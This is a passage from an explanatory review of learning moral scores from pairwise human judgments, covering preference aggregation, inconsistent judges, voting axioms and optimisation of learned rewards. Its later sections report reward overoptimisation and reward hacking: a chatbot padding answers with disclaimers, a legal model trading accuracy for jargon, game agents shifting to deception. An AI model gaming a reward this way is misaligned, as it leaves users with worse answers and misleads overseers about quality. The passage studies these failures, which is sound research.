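Neural networks rarely meet such conditions, but they keep part of the guarantee. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, prove that a label in favour of $a$ over $b$ improves the *gap* between them, if the label has a small enough weight and training has settled. More precisely, the weights must be at a strict local minimum of the loss, where the loss curves upwards in every direction, and the scores must vary smoothly with the weights. Adding the label with a tiny weight $\varepsilon$ then changes the gap by approximately

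$$\varepsilon\,(1-p)\; v^\top H^{-1} v$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model already gave the label, $v$ is the gradient of the gap with respect to the weights, and $H$ is the curvature matrix of the loss. Because the loss curves upwards in every direction, $v^\top H^{-1} v$ is positive for any nonzero $v$.

The formula for the change in the score of $a$ alone has the gradient of that score in place of the first $v$, and the change can be positive or negative. In the apple example, before any labels, $H$ is the identity matrix, $v$ is (−1, 0) and the gradient of the score of $a$ is (1, 0). The gap grows by $0.5\varepsilon$ while the score of $a$ falls by $0.5\varepsilon$.

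The same holds if a judge slightly strengthens an existing label, for instance by moving a slider further towards $a$. If the score is a weighted sum of features with a quadratic penalty on the weights, the changes needn't be small, and adding any number of labels that favour $a$ over $b$ never lowers $a$'s score relative to $b$'s.

The result depends on the loss. A squared loss $(1-g)^2$ pulls every gap towards 1, so if $a$ already leads by 3, another label in its favour reduces the lead. The logistic loss doesn't have this problem. The assumption about training is harder to meet. When a large network can fit every label, the logistic loss has no finite minimiser without regularisation, and developers often stop training early. The theorem doesn't cover either case.

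Bareilles and colleagues also looked at single training steps in six Llama models, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairwise labels without a separate reward model. An answer's score under DPO depends on how much more probable it is under the trained chatbot than under the original. A single step sometimes lowered the preferred answer's score and sometimes raised the rejected answer's. A small enough step on one pair must still widen the gap between the two scores, but it raises the preferred answer's score only if the changes that widen the gap also make that answer more probable.

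### When does a falling score matter?

If the system only has to choose between $a$ and $b$, only the gap between their scores matters. When there are several options, the choice depends on how $a$'s score changes relative to the others, so lowering every score by the same amount has no effect. The plain lie's score fell, but by less than the scores of its two alternatives. In the other example, the apple thief's score fell relative to that of an option no judge had mentioned.

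Bareilles and colleagues call a method *fully pairwise monotone* if adding a label in favour of $a$ never reduces $a$'s lead over any other option. They prove that the Bradley–Terry model with a separate score for each option has this property, and they think language models are unlikely to have it. For rankings, this property seems a better requirement than a rise in $a$'s score.

A fall in the preferred option's score matters when the system compares that score with a fixed threshold. If a program refuses any act that scores below zero, training on a judgment that $a$ is better than $b$ could push $a$ below zero and cause the program to refuse it. A fall can also matter for a chatbot trained with DPO, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 100 percent. Suppose the chatbot gives answers $a$ and $b$ a probability of 40 percent each, and all other answers the remaining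 20 percent. After training on a label that prefers $a$, it might give $a$ 30 percent, $b$ 10 percent and all other answers 60 percent. The chatbot is now three times as likely to give $a$ as $b$, as the judge wanted, but most of its answers are ones the judge never saw.

Falling scores can also affect the people who supply the labels. Fageot and colleagues worry that someone who judges in favor of an option and then sees its score fall may withdraw their judgments, or misreport them to push the scores in the direction they want. On a platform that publishes its scores, this can happen even when the fall is a reasonable inference, as with the stolen apples, unless the platform explains the fall.

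## What happens to the score when moral judgments conflict?

Moral labels can contradict each other even when they all come from one person. Training still gives each option a single score, so it has to resolve every contradiction, and different ways of resolving them favour different judges.

### When one judge changes their answer

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, people chose between the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered the features to make repeats hard to recognise. They analysed responses from 19 people in one study and 52 in another. On easy pairs, where over 99 percent of choices went to the same patient, people almost never changed their answer. On the most divisive pairs, they went against their own usual answer 10 to 14 percent of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second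 study gave the same answer every time for all six repeated pairs.

These figures understate how often two answers conflict. If someone picks one patient 86 percent of the time, two of their answers will differ 24 percent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study with eight features per patient and 404 people who completed at least three sessions. People departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

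The Bradley–Terry model accounts for some of this, since a score gap of 1.8 already implies that a judge will pick the lower-scoring option 14 percent of the time. In the smaller experiments, people were less consistent when their other answers implied similar scores for the two patients. They also took longer over answers that broke their own pattern (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair), which suggests difficulty more than carelessness. This kind of inconsistency lowers the best accuracy any model can reach, but it doesn't bias the scores.

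Drift between sessions is a bigger problem. In the second of the smaller studies, the researchers fitted a separate logistic regression to each session's 60 answers. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 83 percent of all possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on 78 percent. Part of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from having only 60 answers per session, since models of a simulated judge who followed one fixed rule throughout agreed on only 89 percent.

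Keswani and colleagues found that a model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants with the least stable answers than for those with the most stable. Some of this gap is expected by definition, because inconsistent answers are hard to predict. But in three of four tests, errors for the least stable group also grew as more questions passed since training, so some of these people's views or habits were probably changing.

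When a person's answers conflict, it's unclear which ones the score should follow. Many participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. Their early answers are better evidence of what they value if they were getting tired, but their later answers are better evidence if they were working out what matters to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't settle this and suggest also asking people for their reasons.

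### Choosing the next question

Some surveys choose each question based on a person's earlier answers, so that the person's weights can be learned from fewer comparisons. If the person would no longer give those answers, the later questions may be poorly chosen.

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues compared two adaptive methods with random questions, using simulated judges who changed how they weighted the features after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. One adaptive method asked about the pair closest to a tie under the current model. The other, a Bayesian method, asked the question expected to give the most information. With five features and an early change, the Bayesian method overtook random questions within about ten comparisons. With ten features and a later change, both adaptive methods often did no better than random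 questions, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the 50 comparisons.

Adaptive methods also tend to choose close calls, which people answer least consistently. In simulations where judges kept fixed weights and made most of their errors on close pairs, the Bayesian method still learned faster than one that picked questions at random. It lost most of its advantage when the judges' weights varied from one question to the next.

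All the judges were simulated, so the results show when adaptive questions can fail but not how often they do. A survey could check for drift by repeating a few early questions near the end.

### Judgments that go round in a circle

A judge can also contradict themselves without changing their mind. Suppose someone gives the kidney to whichever patient is ahead on more features:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents | Years waiting |
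|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 3 |

A beats B on years gained and dependents, B beats C on years gained and waiting time, and C beats A on dependents and waiting time. The judge follows the rule perfectly and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

If each of these labels appears once in the training data, the model gives all three patients the same score. The three score gaps in the direction of the labels, $s(A)-s(B)$, $s(B)-s(C)$ and $s(C)-s(A)$, always add up to zero. The logistic loss is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, so the combined loss is smallest when the three gaps are equal, which makes each gap zero. The result is the same if the judge makes each choice only 90 percent of the time. In both cases, the model predicts 50 percent for every pair, as it would for a judge with no preference.

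We can split the data into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic remainder. If the Bradley–Terry model held, the log-odds of each choice would equal the gap between the two options' scores. Suppose the log-odds are 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 0.5 for C over A, which correspond to choice rates of 88, 88 and 62 percent. These add up to 4.5 around the loop, whereas score gaps would add up to zero. The cyclic part is a third of that total, 1.5, at each step. Subtracting it leaves 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which are exactly the gaps given by scores of 0.5 for A, 0 for B and −0.5 for C.

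The same method works for any number of options. If the survey covers every pair equally, an option's score is its average log-odds against all the options, counting zero against itself. The cyclic part is what remains after subtracting the score gaps from the log-odds. Mathematicians call this split a Hodge decomposition, and the sums of squares of the two parts add up to the sum of squares of the original log-odds. Here the score gaps contribute 1.5 and the cyclic part 6.75, so the cyclic part makes up 82 percent of the total of 8.25. Training with the pairwise logistic loss gives A, B and C scores of 0.36, 0 and −0.36, which is the same ranking. Both methods put A above C, although the judge usually picks C over A.

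A large cyclic part suggests that no scoring function will predict these choices well. But we need several labels per pair to be confident that a cycle is real, because labeling the three pairs among three options by coin flip produces a cycle a quarter of the time.

### Judges who disagree with each other

Suppose 60 percent of judges always rank three options A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 percent always rank them B, C, A. If each option has its own score and the survey compares all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores are 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C.

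| Preference | Actual share of judges | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

B scores highest, although most judges prefer A to B. Training matches each option's predicted total of wins to its actual total, and the predicted total rises with the option's score, so an option with more actual wins must score higher. B wins 40 percent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, for a total of 1.4. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons with B and 60 percent with C, for a total of 1.2. C's total is 0.4.

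A Borda count that gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it produces the same totals. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the Bradley–Terry order always matches the Borda order if the survey picks pairs uniformly at random and training can give each option any score, with a quadratic penalty to keep the scores finite.

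The order of A and B therefore depends on C. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40. The order also depends on how often the survey compares each pair. If the survey compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, A would come first.

Judges can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 percent falsely said they preferred C to B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and their favourite, A, would win. This is a reason for caution when the people supplying labels have a stake in the result.

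### Hidden context

In the example, each label depends on which group the judge belongs to, but the model's input doesn't include the group. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input. It could be the judge's identity, the instructions the judge received, or a passing mood.

They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. The Pell Grant is US government aid for low-income students. If most users have high incomes, most labels will favour answers that leave it out, and training will teach the chatbot to stop mentioning it. Suppose 80 percent of students have high incomes, and mentioning the grant is worth 10 units to each low-income student and -1 unit to every other student, whose attention it wastes. Mentioning the grant is then worth 1.2 units per student on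 average, but it loses 80 percent of the comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no training method can always avoid this from comparisons alone, however many there are. The labels would be the same if the grant were worth only 2 units to low-income students, but leaving it out would then be better on average.

Ignoring how strongly people feel can also be useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a Borda count gives less weight to extreme values and that catering to a small group with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

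### What unanimous and majority judgments require

Voting theorists compare rules by listing requirements that a good rule should meet, two of which are especially relevant to moral scores. *Pareto optimality* requires that if every judge prefers one option to another, the preferred option scores higher. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores produce that ranking.

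In the 60–40 example, the majority ranking is A, B, C, so the Bradley–Terry order B, A, C breaks the second requirement. It also breaks a weaker requirement, that an option most judges rank first should score highest. Whether this is a fault is debatable, because B is nobody's last choice, while 40 percent of judges rank A last.

Pareto optimality is harder to argue against, and the Bradley–Terry order satisfies it here by putting B above C. The order always satisfies it when every option has its own score, the survey compares all pairs equally often, and each judge ranks the options consistently. If everyone prefers B to C, then anyone who prefers C to some third option also prefers B to that option. So B wins at least as often as C against every other option, and it wins every direct comparison with C.

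This argument fails for scores that a function computes from a description. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that if the score is a weighted sum of features, training can violate both requirements. Their theorem covers the logistic loss, the hinge loss and many others. It holds even if every judge supplies a complete ranking and each judge's own ranking comes from a weighted sum. (The published proof gives one judge the wrong weights, but a correction saves the theorem, according to Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*.)

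### How training can overrule everyone

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a much smaller example of the same problem, which needs only one judge, three options and a limit on the size of the weights.

Suppose each act has two features, how much it helps others and how honest it is, and the judge cares twice as much about honesty as about help. The numbers here are one instance of their example:

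| Act | Help | Honesty | Judge's score (weights 0.5 and 1) | Trained score (weights 0.998 and 0.055) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.998 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.094 |

The judge prefers a to c and c to b. After training, the score ranks b and c incorrectly, although the judge's own weights fit all three labels.

The squares of the weights must add up to 1. Two of the three labels mark act a as more moral, and act a scores far higher on help than the other acts, so training can lower the loss on both labels by putting nearly all the weight on help. Acts b and c are so similar that getting their order wrong adds very little to the loss. Scaled to the same size, the judge's own weights have a total loss of 1.68, compared with 1.34 for the trained weights.

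Without the limit, training could enlarge the judge's weights indefinitely and bring the loss towards zero. But when judges disagree, the labels limit the weights, because a large score gap that fits one judge's labels greatly increases the loss on the labels of a judge who takes the opposite view. In Ge and colleagues' proof, two groups disagree about three widely spaced options, each of which has a close copy. Both groups prefer one copy to its original, but that pair hardly affects the loss, and training puts it in the wrong order.

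When judgments conflict, the score seems especially likely to misorder contrast pairs, since their embeddings may be very similar. If the embeddings are fixed, improving the fit on less similar pairs could make the score miss the difference that decides the moral question. Training the embedding along with the score can reduce this risk by moving the embeddings of the two descriptions apart.

### Would a more flexible function help?

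A function flexible enough to give every option in the data its own score avoids the problem on those options, provided the survey compares all pairs equally often. But a function with fixed flexibility may not be able to do this for every dataset. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can fail for polynomials of any fixed degree. It can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the size of the network's weights is suitably limited.

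In the polynomial proof, two judges care only about the first feature and a third cares only about the second. They disagree about every pair except one, in which one option is slightly better on both features. The proof places the other options so that only one polynomial fits the disputed pairs best. That polynomial slopes downwards at the agreed pair, so the option that is better on both features gets the lower score. For polynomials of degree 2, this takes eight options.

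If the developer knew that both features should only help, the monotonicity constraints from the previous section would rule out this reversal, but not a tie.

These proofs concern fixed embeddings and carefully placed options. They don't show how often a real reward model contradicts unanimous judgments, and Hollender and Kraiczy only conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and transformers. Because complete agreement is rare in a large crowd, they think the requirement matters most when the "judges" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, since an answer that is better by every principle clearly should score higher.

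### Changing the comparisons

A few common or very long comparisons can dominate training, so Hollender and Kraiczy look for data in which none do. Each comparison has a direction and a length, found by subtracting one option's embedding from the other's. They prove that a weighted sum satisfies Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly, the comparisons have the same length, and at least two judges' weights point in different directions. The guarantee also covers pairs that nobody compared.

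The proof uses symmetry. With uniform data, each judge's loss depends only on the size of the learned weights and the angle between them and the judge's own weights. If the learned weights contradict a unanimous preference, rotating them towards the direction that all judges prefer, without changing their size, reduces their angle to every judge's weights. This lowers every judge's loss, so the original weights can't have been the best.

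Even with uniform directions, Pareto optimality can still fail if comparisons in some directions are longer than in others. The lengths may vary, as long as they vary in the same way for every direction and every judge. A developer can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference between embeddings by its length before training. Uniform directions are much harder to arrange, because an embedding with 4,096 numbers has far more directions than any moral survey could cover. The theorem is therefore more useful as a reason to check for lopsided data than as a procedure to follow.

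Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with uniform data, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it's desirable in this setting. If 51 percent of judges share one set of weights and 49 percent share another, the property requires the learned weights to match the larger group's exactly. If two percent of judges then move from the larger group to the smaller one, the learned weights have to jump to the other set. A developer may prefer weights between the two.

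### How far is a linear score from meeting the requirements?

Nasipuri and colleagues keep the weighted sum and add a separate correction, or *slack*, to each option's score:

$$s(c) = \theta \cdot x_c + \varepsilon_c$$

Here $x_c$ is the option's list of features, $\theta$ the weights and $\varepsilon_c$ the slack. Suppose three options have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A weighted sum can only rank them in that order or the reverse, so the middle option never comes first. With a weight of 1 and a slack of 1.001 for the middle option, the scores become 0, 2.001 and 2, which puts the middle option first.

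The method finds the smallest total slack that makes the scores agree with every unanimous pair and every majority by at least a chosen margin $\eta$. If the majorities form cycles, it drops enough majority pairs to break the cycles but keeps all the unanimous ones. It also limits each weight to between −1 and 1, because large weights could otherwise make the slack look small.

The slack can get large. With $m$ options and a required margin of $\eta$, some datasets need a total slack of at least $\frac{\eta}{2}\lfloor m^2/4 \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down. For 100 options and a margin of 0.01, that is 12.5, or an average of 0.125 per option. The total stays below a fixed bound only if the margin shrinks roughly as $1/m^2$.

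Slack is specific to the options it was fitted to, so it can't help score a new one. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second version that also penalises the weighted sum for each pair it ranks wrongly without the slack. On one real dataset with labels from individual annotators, the resulting weighted sum violated 16 percent fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry model. The gain is useful but modest, and many violations remained.

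### Other ways to combine the judges

Ge and colleagues propose replacing the loss with a voting rule. The *Copeland rule* ranks options by how many others they beat in majority votes. Their version fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers only the options that a weighted sum can put there without overruling a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most majority wins. If each judge's ranking comes from a weighted sum, this satisfies both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. But it requires the majority preference for every pair, which a survey can only estimate, and it treats a 51 percent majority the same as a 99 percent one.

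Another approach is to keep the disagreement in the model. In the 60–40 example, the main options give quite different results:

| Method | Order from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Single Bradley–Terry score | B, A, C |
| Copeland rule | A, B, C |
| Separate scores for each group | A, B, C for one group and B, C, A for the other |
| Distribution over scores, ranked by a low score | B, C, A |

Separate scores describe both groups perfectly, but a system that makes one decision for everyone still has to combine them. Noothigattu and colleagues, for example, averaged the weights of Moral Machine voters. Separate scores also require more labels, and someone has to decide which groups get their own score.

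A distribution over scores gives each option a range of possible values instead of one. In the example, B could always score 1 and C always 0, while A scores 2 60 percent of the time and −1 otherwise. This reproduces all three vote shares. But A would get the same votes if its high score were 10 instead of 2, which would raise its average from 0.8 to 5.6 and put it above B. The distribution shows that judges disagree about A, but not how large the moral difference between the options is.

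Siththaranjan and colleagues tested distributions on chatbot answers, some of which people had labelled for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version, the model gives each option a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\tau$, and training minimises

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\tau(a)^2+\tau(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The differences between the options' means accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores on helpfulness labels alone and 77 percent on harmlessness labels, but only 53 percent when the researchers mixed the two. The method had detected the hidden context without being told which label answered which question.

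They then tested how often the models scored a harmful answer above a safe one when a prompt tried to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels did so 25 percent of the time. A version that predicts a probability for each of several possible scores did so 32 percent of the time when the researchers used its average score, but 13 percent when they used a score near the bottom of each answer's distribution. With the low score, its accuracy on helpfulness was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model. The benefit therefore came from caution about disputed answers. This caution gives a lot of power to whoever dislikes an option most, which is sensible for dangerous instructions but could also block a reform that a minority opposes.

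### AllotNet, a mixture of scores

A *mixture* learns several scoring functions and how much each one applies to a given judge. *AllotNet* does this for choices about who should receive humanitarian aid first. It has eight sets of weights, which it calls experts, over 15 features. Seven features are ethical criteria, and the others include the kind of person receiving the aid and how similar that person is to the judge. A small network called a gate looks at the judge's language, country, assigned role and other details, then decides how to mix the experts:

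$$s(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{8} g_k \,(B_k \cdot x) + 0.3\, r(x)$$

Here $g_k$ is expert $k$'s share, $B_k$ contains its weights, and $r$ is a small neural network that corrects for what the weighted sums miss. The shares add up to 1.

Suppose the model had only two experts and no correction. The first expert gives 2 points to the option that meets greater need, and the second gives 2 points to the other option, which helps more people. For a judge with a share of 0.75 for the first expert and 0.25 for the second, the options score 1.5 and 0.5, so the model gives the first option a 73 percent chance of being judged more moral. With the shares reversed, the chance is 27 percent.

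AllotNet's mixture averages the experts' scores before turning them into probabilities, so two judges with the same recorded details always get the same scores. If none of those details predicted which side of the 60–40 split a judge was on, AllotNet would again fit one score to both groups.

So far, AllotNet has been trained only on synthetic data. The developer wrote down the moral views of an imaginary population, generated 104 million responses from them, and tested whether AllotNet could recover those views. It passed all sixteen planned checks, though the paper says that two are weaker than their titles suggest. It scored 0.67 at recovering the population's hidden groups, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

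These results show that the method can find groups when they exist and data are plentiful, but not that real people's views on aid divide into eight types or that the gate could find those types in a survey of ordinary size. The planned study of real people will collect only several thousand comparisons for each part of its sample, and the paper names a simpler statistical model as the comparison for data on that scale. Outsiders can't assess the seven criteria yet because the project is keeping them secret until 2030 to avoid influencing future participants.

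### The case for a single score

A hospital with one kidney must choose one patient, however many scoring functions it uses. Keeping a separate scoring function for each group postpones that decision, and combining the scores later gives more influence to groups whose scores happen to be larger. A single score at least makes the compromise explicit and is easier to check.

Some apparent disagreement is also noise. Two people with identical views who each follow them 86 percent of the time on a hard pair will disagree about that pair 24 percent of the time. With only a few labels from each person, a model that sorts people into groups by their values could put these two in different groups.

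Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a result that supports pooling in such cases. If the hidden context shifts each option's value by a random amount drawn independently from the same distribution, then under mild conditions the Bradley–Terry order matches the order of the options' average values. Moods and small mistakes may come close to meeting this condition, but the Pell Grant example doesn't, because income changes the value of that answer far more than the value of most others.

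Pooling people's answers may make predictions about individuals worse. In the larger kidney study, a model trained on everyone's answers had higher error rates than models each trained on one person's answers, for both stable and unstable participants. But the pooled model was an adapted language model (GPT-2) and the individual models were small neural networks, so pooling may not explain the whole difference.

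A developer can check whether pooling is reasonable by having several people label the same pairs and having some of them relabel those pairs later. If people contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, a single score loses little information. If each person is consistent but the group splits, as in the 60–40 example, more labels will make the score more precise without resolving the disagreement.

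## What happens when a system chooses actions by maximising the score?

Predicting which of two acts judges will prefer is easier than choosing an act. Suppose a scoring function is perfect except on one act in every 1,000, which is terrible but gets far too high a score. Only about 0.2 percent of random held-out pairs include such an act, so the function orders the other 99.8 percent correctly. But if a system scores 1,000 possible acts and takes the highest, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them is one of these terrible acts, and the system will then pick one.

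### Why the winner is usually overrated

Small, ordinary errors cause trouble too. Take several acts that are all equally good, and suppose each score is off by an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$. The errors average zero, but the winner's error doesn't, because only a lucky error can put an act first. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect for business decisions. It grows with the number of acts:

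| Acts compared | Winner's expected overestimate if all acts are equally good | The same if true values vary as much as the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85$s$ | 0.60$s$ |
| 10 | 1.54$s$ | 1.09$s$ |
| 100 | 2.51$s$ | 1.77$s$ |
| 1,000 | 3.24$s$ | 2.29$s$ |

(The case of three equally good acts is Smith and Winkler's own illustration, which the forum entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces.)

If $s$ is 0.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale, the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good acts gets a score about 1.6 too high. The model then predicts that 83 percent of judges would prefer that act to an equally good one with an accurate score.

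In the last column, half of the winner's apparent lead over the average act is real. Choosing the top score among 100 acts still yields an act 1.77$s$ better than average, although its apparent lead is twice that. The expected disappointment shrinks further as the acts' true values move apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in a correction to their paper.

Choosing the act with the highest score does no harm when all the acts are equally good, but it can when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose one familiar act has a true score of 1, which the function gets exactly right, and 100 unfamiliar acts have true scores of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. When the function compares the familiar act with one unfamiliar act, it ranks the familiar one higher 84 percent of the time. But a system choosing between the familiar act and ten unfamiliar ones picks an unfamiliar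 one 82 percent of the time, and with all 100 it almost always does.

### Errors that several acts share

The table assumes independent errors. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, the winner's expected overestimate is half as large, because the shared part of the errors raises or lowers all the scores together. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which every score is too high by the same constant. The options are still ranked perfectly, so maximising the score does no damage.

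Errors shared by only some of the acts are more dangerous. Suppose 100 equally good acts fall into ten groups of ten, and all the acts in a group have the same error. The winner's expected overestimate falls from 2.51$s$ to 1.54$s$, but the top ten acts all come from one overrated group, so comparing the winner with the runners-up wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Training a model to maximise the score makes shared errors worse. Suppose 5 percent of a chatbot's answers to moral questions include a solemn disclaimer, and the score overrates those answers by 2 points. A system that chooses from a fixed list can pick such an answer only if the list contains one. Training can teach the chatbot to add the disclaimer to nearly every answer, and then to write longer and more solemn disclaimers that no judge has compared. Purely random errors have no such pattern for the chatbot to learn.

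Ordinary accuracy figures can miss this. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that developers usually measure accuracy on benchmark pairs, but training applies the reward model to whatever the chatbot currently produces. If those outputs differ a lot from the benchmark pairs, the measured accuracy may be misleading.

### How over-optimisation looks in reward models

The best measurements come from general reward models for chatbots, not from moral scores. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labels by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, mostly on those labels. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and checked the results with the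 large one.

The small model's score kept rising. The large model's score, which counts as the truth here, rose at first and then fell. When the system generates $n$ answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, a method called *best-of-n*, the true score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

where $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the chatbot's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the true score peaks at 1.00 with about 150 answers. It drops to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

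Random error that is independent of the true value and normally distributed can't explain the fall. It would make the winner overrated, as in the table, but a higher score would still mean a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better in every training pair, a reward model may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps. A smooth score only limits how fast such an error can grow. Bigger reward models and more labels both delayed the fall. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely learned anything.

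Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much good a given number of labels can do. In their theoretical model, the true values of the answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the expected improvement over the starting chatbot is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

$M$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ is the share of answers that suit a given prompt, and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed between the new chatbot's answers and the old one's. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and the labels give no information about the others. At best, a system can find the top answer among those compared, and the maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with the number of draws. If $p$ is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000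 raises the limit set by the labels by only 37 percent.

Their experiments support this. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the judges, and smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, learned from 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. On each of 128 new prompts, the smaller models chose among up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best true gain, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in $M$. The pattern persisted when noise reversed a third of the labels. These are best-case gains, because Aouad and colleagues used the true score to find the most favourable number of answers, which a developer with only the learned score could not do.

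Decline can also begin early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model against an imperfect reward. On 320 held-out questions, 141 answers changed from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The answers also grew by an average of 86 words and used more citations and legal jargon.

A decline is not inevitable, and depends on how the score's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a 2025 analysis in which results can improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline immediately, or decline and then improve. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising an imperfect reward too hard must eventually make results worse.

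The closest example involving morality is the model from *Consistency Is Not Validity*, which learned by judging its own moral arguments in pairs. For each dilemma from a classic novel, it wrote eight arguments and compared all 28 pairs in both orders. The reward favoured words such as "must" and "should" more than any other stylistic feature, and the model used them more as training went on. Indirect, hedged advice fell from 25.5 to 6.2 percent of its answers on everyday problems. Its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables also fell, from 56.5 to 53.4 percent. This drop is small, and the reward measured the quality of arguments rather than acts, but the result suggests that training can improve how moral reasoning sounds without improving the judgments.

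### Moral scores in text games

Researchers have tested using moral scores to choose actions mostly in text adventures, where a program reads a description and types a command. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) rated the severity of every harmful act in 25 such games from 1 to 3. Their agent learns which commands earn points. They added a moral check that subtracts 10 from the estimated value of any command that looks immoral, which in practice bans the command.

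One version of the check used a pleasantness score learned from pairs in the ETHICS dataset and banned any command that scored below a fixed threshold. Another used a classifier trained to label single acts as wrong or not wrong.

| Moral check | Harm to others per game | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.7% |
| Pleasantness score | 2.44 | 4.0% |
| Right-or-wrong classifier | 1.90 | 3.6% |
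| The games' own annotations | 0.13 | 3.5% |

The score learned from pairs cut harm by 22 percent, and the classifier cut it by 39 percent. (The paper's text gives 64 percent for the classifier, but its tables don't support that figure.) The pleasantness score did better on the most serious acts alone, at 0.040 against 0.054. Neither check came close to the 0.13 that perfect moral information made possible. The agents also completed very little of each game, so the test provides little evidence of how a more capable player would get round the check.

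Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) used only classifiers in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*. They took agents already trained to earn points and mixed their choices with those of a classifier for one kind of wrongdoing, such as killing or deception. They tested the agents in ten games from the MACHIAVELLI collection.

| Agent | Points | All violations (random play = 100) | Killing (random play = 100) |
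|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | 29.7 | 162 | 162 |
| Classifier with half the weight | 15.6 | 100 | 101 |
| Classifier with all the weight | 11.9 | 95 | 50 |
| Moral penalty during training | 27.7 | 106 | 102 |
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |

When the classifier had full control, the agent killed much less but earned no more points than random play. Mujtaba and colleagues' method led to about as many total violations as an earlier one that penalises immoral acts during training, although they present theirs as better aligned. The earlier method also kept nearly all the points. The new method's advantages are that it needs no retraining and can target one kind of wrong.

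Trying to reduce one kind of wrongdoing can increase another. When killing and physical harm fell, deception and spying tended to rise, and vice versa, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in the games. Flipping the classifiers' preferences also made agents that had learned to behave well commit more violations.

### A proposal for cars

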